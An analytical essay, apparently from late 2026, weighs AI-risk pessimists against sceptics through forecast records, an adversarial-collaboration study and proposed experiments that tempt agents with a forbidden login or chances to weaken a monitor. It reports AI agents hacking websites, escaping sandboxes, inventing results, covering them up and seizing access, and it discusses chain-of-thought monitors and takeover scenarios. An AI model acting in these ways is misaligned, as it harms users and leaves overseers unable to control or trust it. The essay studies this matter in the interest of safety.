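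Some of this asymmetry is legitimate. Suppose a model would attempt a certain kind of deception in 10% of tests if the pessimists were right and 1% if they were wrong. One attempt multiplies the odds in their favour by ten, while one clean test reduces them by only about 9%, so it would take about 24 independent clean tests to cancel out one attempt. A pessimist may say that capable models recognise tests, which would make clean results count for less, but that claim needs its own evidence.

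Defenders of Yudkowsky and Soares who replied to Barnett and his co-authors made two reasonable points. An argument about systems that don't exist yet has to rely partly on logic, because some problems may appear only in very capable systems. And an AI's preferences don't have to be alien to be dangerous, since a superintelligent human with selfish preferences would be dangerous. But neither point shows that the failures of current models support the theory.

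Sceptics can make the same mistake. When a model fails, they may say it cannot really plan, and when it succeeds, they may say the success was only engineering. *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* describes a 2022 discussion of GPT-3 that included both camps. Aaronson recalled that Pinker and three others were more impressed by the model's blunders, while he and the blogger Scott Alexander were more impressed by its abilities.

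In slides for a talk at Harvard, LeCun (2024) called language models that write one token at a time "doomed", arguing that small errors would compound until long answers were almost always wrong. This has not held for reasoning models such as R1-Zero, which became more accurate as their answers grew longer because they can go back and correct mistakes.

LeCun had added that the problem was not fixable "without a major redesign". If training a model to reason counts as a major redesign, his prediction still holds, but on that reading it ruled out very little. Brown University (2026) reports that he still sees language models as essentially a dead end, though he says in *Learning Abstractions* (2026) that he was surprised by how well simple prediction worked for text.

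Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) handled the evidence better when GPT-5 disappointed many people in 2025. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they warned readers not to take this as support for their thesis. Their claim is about how slowly society absorbs AI, so a weak model does little to confirm it and a strong model does little to refute it. Christiano's advance list of what a gold medal would and would not change is just as useful, because it prevented him from choosing an interpretation afterwards.

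### Who was right about capability

Pessimists have a good recent record on how fast AI would improve, as do others who expected rapid progress. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with what happened over the previous 18 months. The general public and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they said would happen in six months generally took six to 18 months.

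| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
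| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | Median AI researcher: about 2054 | September 2026 |

The last forecast comes from a December 2024 survey of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027. He thinks his early forecasts were too low partly because he expected the faster progress that began in 2024 to slow back towards the older trend.

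Although some developments came faster than expected, most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would have no large effect on economic output or employment by now. This supports the sceptics who separate what AI can do from how quickly society changes. Christiano's predicted economic speed-up has not appeared either, but he expected it shortly before the most dangerous systems, so it may still come.

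By Todd's account, events have moved at 70% to 90% of the speed described in *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, which makes it one of the most accurate forecasts of the period. In one of its two endings, a superintelligent system hides its goals until people trust it, then kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030. The scenario's accuracy about revenue and benchmarks is a reason to take its dates seriously, but it is hardly any evidence about what goals such a system would have, because a scenario with the same growth and a friendly ending would have been equally accurate so far.

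Suppose a sceptic thinks there is a 50% chance of very powerful AI by 2035 and a 2% chance of catastrophe if it arrives, so she puts the overall risk at 1%. If new results convince her that powerful AI is certain to arrive by then, her estimate rises to 2%. A pessimist who starts with the same 50% but sees an 80% chance of catastrophe if it arrives goes from 40% to 80%. Both estimates double, but the gap between them grows from 39 to 78 percentage points because the two still disagree about how likely powerful AI is to cause a catastrophe.

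Misjudging AI's capabilities also doesn't make someone complacent about its risks. In the survey that produced the 2054 estimate, the researchers as a group expected progress in mathematics decades too late, but more than half of the 1,580 gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites the same survey to point out that most of the respondents were academics with no company to promote.

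### The public dispute of autumn 2026

Alexander was answering a charge that had become common since September, when people inside the AI companies began issuing much stronger warnings. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Nearly three years earlier, press reports had named him one of the two researchers behind Q*. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger and put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10%.

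Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called for slower development. ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) reports his warning that a swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies spent more time on safeguards. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, responded to calls for a pause by saying that America could not stop because China would not.

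Sceptics accepted that the incidents had happened but drew different conclusions from them. After an OpenAI agent broke into a website for Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, Korman argued in *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity* (2026) that the real danger was mundane and that the labs' fixation on a coming "machine god" was making it worse. Marcus agreed in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026) that AI was already doing harm and posed many real risks, but dismissed Coxon's suggestion that humanity might be gone within five years. The security researcher Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, who sits on a risk council at OpenAI, called such arguments "sci-fi" in ABC News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026) and said they helped the labs recruit certain kinds of people.

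The science writer Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, went further and described extinction by AI as a story that the industry had imposed. Alexander replied that several company leaders had given the same warnings before they had companies. This is a good answer to the claim that they invented the danger to sell products, but it doesn't show that the companies act on what they believe. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, pointed out that OpenAI had worked to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits.

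The longest exchange was between Alexander and the psychologist Steven Pinker. It began when Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate. Pinker declined and set out his objections in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026). He argued that intelligence is not a single quantity that can grow without limit. In his view, any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

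Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, answered that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, and that nobody has a good reason to expect progress to stop just short of human ability. In 2022, GPT-3 could not work out how many trophies are on a table if someone puts down two and then another. Alexander reminded Pinker of his doubt that larger models would overcome such failures. GPT-4 could answer the question, and a later OpenAI model solved a Millennium Prize problem. Pinker's predictions about capability failed, and he should lose some credit for that. But Alexander's reply is about how capable AI will become, and he needs a separate argument to show that a more capable system would turn against people.

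In his second reply, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, Pinker (2026) attacked the plausibility of the *AI 2027* ending and noted that Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, puts the chance of extinction at between one in five and one in three. Robbins (2026), in the satirical scorecard *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, quotes Pinker calling such figures "moods with decimal points". Pinker has a point about false precision, because nobody can check a probability of extinction against a record of past extinctions. But anyone who decides how much to spend on prevention relies on some estimate, and stating a number at least lets others ask which results would change it. Robbins also observes that Pinker and Alexander agree that AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it without banning it.

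People who share the pessimistic reading can disagree just as sharply about what to do. Alexander argues against worried employees resigning at once and alerting governments and the press. He wants to keep open a plan in which the more careful companies race ahead, build very powerful AI first, and use their lead to make it safe before releasing it. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, the cryptocurrency pioneer Vitalik Buterin (2026) objects that this is much the same as the openly nationalist case for winning the race, since both rest on the belief that "we are the good guys". Buterin says he has only medium confidence in his own view, and thinks anyone more confident about where AI is heading is "totally crazy".

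## What evidence would tell the two views apart?

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, paid 22 people who disagreed about AI risk to look for evidence that would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) calls the method adversarial collaboration. Opponents describe each other's views fairly, then agree in advance on what would count as evidence.

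Eleven participants were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The other eleven, the concerned group, were mostly AI safety researchers whom staff at Open Philanthropy, the study's funder, had recommended or approved. Everyone estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The study defined this as either extinction or a collapse that keeps the population below a million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

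The sceptics' median estimate began at 0.10% and the concerned group's at 25%. After eight weeks of reading, written debate and video calls, the medians were 0.12% and 20%. Six people in the concerned group had lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed the change to how governments and the public had reacted to GPT-4, not to anything the sceptics had said. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the gap.

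The concerned and sceptical groups agreed that powerful AI is likely to come, and both put the chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100 at about 90%. They disagreed about what would follow and how fast. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics gave a 30% chance of a severe outcome within the next thousand years, such as AI halving the population or making most lives miserable, and the concerned group gave 40%.

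The narrow definition of catastrophe may also exaggerate the disagreement. One commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* largely shared the concerned group's estimates but thought extinction perhaps a fifth as likely as extremely bad outcomes in general. But the two groups were still far apart (1% and 32%) on the chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within five years.

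### How the study measured a good question

Participants and organisers thought of about 250 possible cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change someone's estimate of the risk. Nearly all would have an answer by 2030. The organisers collected ten-minute forecasts on 33 of them and longer forecasts on four. Each person estimated the chance of a "yes" and the risk of catastrophe if the answer was yes. The organisers used these estimates to work out the risk if the answer was no.

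A question is informative if it has a real chance of moving the estimate a long way. The study's measure combines the two:

information = P(yes) × D(risk if yes, risk now) + P(no) × D(risk if no, risk now)

D(p, q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

D is the improvement a forecaster should expect in her score when she replaces an old estimate q with a better-informed estimate p. In an example from Rosenberg and colleagues, Alice puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% and gives a 35% chance that AI will show by 2030 that it can copy itself and avoid shutdown. Her estimate would rise to 28% if it does and fall to 15.7% if it doesn't. With natural logarithms, D is 0.0184 in the first case and 0.0061 in the second, so the expected improvement from learning the answer is 0.35 × 0.0184 + 0.65 × 0.0061 = 0.0104. That is about 2% of the 0.500 she should expect from learning for certain whether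 the catastrophe will happen. The concerned group's best questions scored about as well.

For each group, the most informative question was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. The sceptics looked to superforecasters, and the concerned group looked to five alignment researchers, including Soares, Christiano and Ngo. These answers don't help much, because they don't identify the evidence that would change those people's minds.

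The best question for bringing the sides together was whether METR or a similar group would conclude that leading models could plan their own replication, acquire resources and evade deactivation outside a test. In one pair of participants, the sceptic put the risk at 0.2% and the concerned participant put it at 22.9%. A "yes" would widen the gap between them from about 23 percentage points to 30, because the concerned participant would become more worried and the sceptic's estimate would hardly change. A "no" would narrow the gap to 19, and both thought this answer more likely, so on average the answer would narrow the gap by about one point, or roughly 5%.

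No question could have been expected to do much better with the sceptics. A person's possible future estimates must average out to her present one, so someone whose estimate is 0.1% can give at most a one-in-ten chance to finding evidence that would raise it to 1%.

The forecasts were also unstable. The concerned group's median risk estimate was 37% when it spent ten minutes imagining two AI disasters, the second worse than the first, but 17% when it spent about an hour on the same question. Each group had only eleven people, so the exact rankings of most questions mean little.

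### Which questions have resolved

The table gives the median answers to four of the questions, with the concerned group first and the sceptics second.

| Event by 2030 | Chance of it | Risk if yes | Risk if no | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI solves a Millennium Prize problem, an unsolved Hilbert problem or the Collatz conjecture | 10% / 20% | 20% / 0.12% | 24% / 0.10% | Happened in September 2026 |
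| METR or a similar group finds that models can replicate, acquire resources and evade deactivation | 25% / 1% | 25% / 1% | 23% / 0.10% | Open |
| A developer tries to disable an AI that cost at least $10 million after it seeks power | 30% / 5% | 30% / 0.20% | 18% / 0.12% | Arguably close |
| Three of the five alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% / 3% | 6% / 0.10% | 32% / 0.10% | Open |

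The mathematics question resolved first. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a solution produced by an internal AI system, showing that the equations of fluid motion can break down in finite time. The sceptics had thought an AI solution of this kind twice as likely as the concerned group had. The sceptics had expected it to barely change their estimate of catastrophic risk, and the concerned group had expected it to lower theirs slightly.

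The question about disabling an AI is harder to judge. Under its terms, hacking and evading a developer's restrictions count as seeking power, and OpenAI's agents did both in 2026. OpenAI suspended or restricted access to the models involved, but it is unclear whether this counts as an attempt to disable them. The July attack on Hugging Face is also relevant to METR's question because the agents acquired computers and login details, but it did not show that they could replicate and survive outside OpenAI's systems.

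Newer panels have continued to underestimate AI's mathematical ability. In the institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and experts expected 2030, but it happened in 2025. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that superforecasters on the institute's current panel gave a 10% chance that anyone, human or AI, would solve another Millennium problem by the end of 2026. On 20 November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis.

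Yudkowsky called this result the "obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI", one that people had named in advance. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had imagined a machine that turned the solar system into computers to prove the hypothesis. The real proof took 17 million lines of computer-checked code, and no such takeover occurred. That is only weak evidence against Bostrom, because his imagined machine could already overpower humanity. Williams suggests that the ability may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and programming, and that a model could prove the hypothesis and still struggle to plan a wedding.

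The proof is a good test of capability forecasts, but it does little to resolve the disagreement about catastrophe. A better test of that disagreement would examine what agents do when a forbidden action would help them, or what they pursue when nobody has given them a goal.

### Six tests of the disagreement

| Observation | Pessimists expect | Sceptics expect | Late 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
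| Unwanted actions rise with task length when training is the same | A rise, because longer plans give more reason to take shortcuts | No rise once tasks are equally difficult | Unclear: agents cheat more on long tasks, but those are also harder | Length and difficulty usually increase together |
| Goals persist across unrelated tasks without prompting | The same unintended aim reappears | Aims change with the instructions | Unproven: the July agents' aim lasted through shared notes | A model may hide an aim during tests |
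| Failures on long tasks become more systematic or more random | More systematic | More random, or systematic only where the reward is faulty | Mixed: the hot-mess study found more randomness between runs, but many July agents erred consistently within one | A faulty instruction can also cause consistent errors |
| Safety training on short tasks carries over to long ones | It weakens as tasks get longer | It carries over, with ordinary repairs | Partly: OpenAI's long-running model broke limits in ways earlier tests had missed, and further training helped | Forgetting a rule looks like ignoring it |
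| Success on well-specified tasks extends to open-ended ones | It follows soon after | A wide gap remains | The gap is narrowing but still large in research | People have to grade the work, and success says little about goals |
| Agents try to keep resources after a task ends | Some do, without any instruction | They don't, unless training rewarded it | Largely untested: many July agents sought access to shared systems, but while still working | An agent may simply forget to clean up |

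Many sceptics already expect AI to become capable of open-ended work, so its success there would do little to persuade them. It would be much stronger evidence if AI agents showed persistent goals and hoarded resources, because a sceptic who regards agents as tools has no particular reason to expect either.

To test for persistent goals, researchers could give one model 50 unrelated tasks, such as translating a contract or repairing a website, and erase its notes after each. Every task would include an opportunity irrelevant to the work, such as a chance to weaken a monitor or copy the model's own files. Occasional misuse of different opportunities would look like carelessness. If the model repeatedly copied its own files during translation, programming and bookkeeping tasks but passed up the other opportunities, an aim that persists across tasks would be a better explanation than carelessness.

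To test for systematic failures, researchers could split a single week-long run into hours and check whether the errors in each hour push the result in the same direction. They would then correct any faulty instruction and run the task again. If the errors still pushed the result in that direction, the instruction was not the cause.

A developer could test whether safety training carries over to longer tasks by using only tasks of under an hour to train a model to respect its permissions, then measuring its behaviour on tasks of one, eight and 40 hours. Half of the runs would include regular reminders of the rules. If the reminders restored good behaviour, the problem would be memory, which developers already know how to improve.

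### A test of length without difficulty

The effect of task length deserves the most careful test, because the main practical result of better planning is that agents can carry out longer tasks. Researchers could rule out differences in training by using the same trained model for every run. They would also have to keep the difficulty constant and give agents in long runs no more opportunities to misbehave than agents in short ones.

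Researchers could begin with programming jobs that each take a person about 15 minutes and that the agent almost never fails. Four jobs in a row make a one-hour task, and 64 make a 16-hour task. Each job uses the result of the one before. If the agent fails a job, software supplies the correct result so that later jobs don't become harder.

The instructions ask the agent to finish as quickly as possible and forbid it to use other teams' accounts. Once in each run, it comes across a login for another team's computers, with a note giving their speed. The computers are copies that the researchers control, so using the login harms nobody. There are four versions:

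| Version | Jobs in the task | When the login appears | Benefit of using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | At the start | Speeds up 4 jobs |
| B | 64 | At the start | Speeds up 64 jobs |
| C | 64 | Before the last 4 jobs | Speeds up 4 jobs |
| D | 64 | At the start | None: the computers are no faster |

The test measures how often the agent uses the login, as a share of runs. Researchers should count these uses from the computers' records, not from the agent's written reasoning, which may leave out its motives. They should also assign runs to versions at random, erase shared storage between runs and publish their analysis plan beforehand. With 400 runs of each version, the test would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 6%.

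If agents used the login more in B than in A, but no more in D than in A, the most likely reason would be that forbidden access becomes more attractive as more work remains. Pessimists predict this, and sceptics should become more worried. If the rate rose in C but not in B, the long run itself would have made agents less likely to follow the rule, since an agent in C has no more to gain than one in A. Developers could respond with reminders or better memory, as sceptics would expect. If all four rates were about the same, pessimists should give less weight to the idea that longer tasks are dangerous in themselves.

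Suppose both sides agree beforehand that a clear rise from A to B has a 60% chance if longer planning by itself makes overstepping more likely, and a 20% chance if it doesn't. A sceptic who thought there was a 10% chance that longer planning has this effect should move to 25% after a clear rise. A pessimist who started at 50% should fall to 33% if there is no clear rise. These are probabilities of the effect, not of catastrophe, which would also require other steps.

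The researchers could then run all four versions again with more test-time compute. If the difference between A and B grew when the same model reasoned for longer, that would be direct evidence that better planning had increased the misbehaviour.

A small addition to the experiment would test whether agents keep resources after a task ends. After the last job, the researchers would tell the agent that the task is over, ask it to give up all access, and leave it running for an hour. If an agent in version D saved a copy of the login, sceptics would find that particularly hard to explain, because the login had never been useful for its work.

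The model might still recognise the set-up as a test. Basing the temptations on real incidents would make this less likely. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that by May 2026 METR had documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions. The cases included sandbox escapes, invented results and attempted cover-ups.

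A positive result would also need an explanation. METR wants independent investigators to be able to run the models involved, search the training data for similar behaviour and train versions of them without parts of that data. If the rise from A to B disappeared when researchers removed tasks that had rewarded rule-breaking, the cause would be a particular flaw in training, not long-range planning in general. The outside investigators of the July attack did not have this access to the main model.

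### Planning as a warning sign in safety rules

Developers and regulators have begun to act before anyone has settled these questions. In their rules, they treat long-range planning as a reason to examine a model more closely, but they don't assume that a better planner will have bad goals.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets formal thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. It places "long-range autonomy" in a second tier, for abilities that might cause severe harm but do not yet meet OpenAI's criteria for formal tracking. The worry is that a model could carry out a long series of actions, such as an entire cyberattack, without a person directing it. The same tier covers self-replication, undermining safeguards and deliberately doing badly in tests.

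Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in September 2025, comes closer to the theory of instrumental convergence. It defines levels of "instrumental reasoning", the first of which a model reaches when it understands its situation and can act stealthily well enough that, without extra safeguards, Google could not rule out the model undermining human control. One proposed safeguard is an automatic monitor that reads the model's chain of thought. Google accepts that this will not be enough for a model that can reason effectively in ways people can't monitor, and that the alternatives still need research. That research is more urgent now that GPT-6 Astra can do more without writing out its reasoning.

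The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers of the most advanced models who sign its safety chapter must assess four risks, including loss of control. The code lists "long-horizon planning, forecasting, or strategising" among the relevant capabilities. It lists tendencies separately, including power-seeking and harmful resistance to having goals changed.

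This separation fits the evidence better than a rule based on planning ability alone, because a finished model's training strongly affects whether it misuses that ability. But none of these versions sets a time horizon at which planning becomes dangerous, or requires developers to measure how unwanted behaviour changes with task length. A developer could therefore record a large planning gain without knowing whether it had made the model less safe.

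### Evidence from below the danger threshold

Some pessimists would give all of these tests little weight, because the tests involve AIs that could not yet defeat human opposition. The doubts that Cohen and his co-authors raise about fake opportunities also support this view.

Hadshar found a similar attitude among the researchers she interviewed for her 2023 review. Several said evidence from existing systems was only a small part of why they were worried. One put the weight at roughly 60% theory and 40% examples. Another agreed that the details of what AI could do at the time were not very important to their view. They had reason to expect few examples, since power-seeking might appear only in more capable or more goal-directed systems.

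That explanation was reasonable because it could be tested. It implied that examples should appear as agents improved, and the July attack was arguably one. If agents had worked for days without ever seeking unauthorised access, the explanation would have been less believable.

There is also some evidence that behaviour can change suddenly. Hadshar cites a 2022 experiment by Pan and colleagues in which more capable reinforcement learning agents, given faulty goals, departed further from what the designers wanted, sometimes abruptly. The experiment used simple systems, but it supports the worry that a series of good results could end without much warning.

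The objection goes too far in dismissing all evidence from systems below the threshold. If good behaviour by weaker systems can't count against the pessimists' view, then bad behaviour by those systems can't count for it, and pessimists can't cite the July attack. Their view then needs support from elsewhere. The power-seeking theorems don't provide enough, because they leave out training. One of Hadshar's interviewees conceded that theoretical arguments of this kind are weaker than the evidence people normally use to judge expensive policies.

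Researchers can test part of the threshold argument on a small scale. In a simulated office, they could let a model break a minor rule for some benefit and vary its chance of getting caught from 99% to 1%. If many models followed the rule until they were likely to get away with breaking it, then abruptly started breaking it, this would support the claim that good behaviour can depend on weakness. If they kept following the rule even when they were unlikely to be caught, a much stronger system could still be dangerous, but pessimists would have less reason to assume that its good behaviour was only a strategy.

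Sceptics also extrapolate when they expect ordinary repairs to keep working, because they apply results from systems that people can correct to systems that people might not be able to correct. They could support this expectation by showing that safety measures built for one generation of models work unchanged on the next. The shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which overstepped more than its predecessor, is a small piece of evidence against their view.
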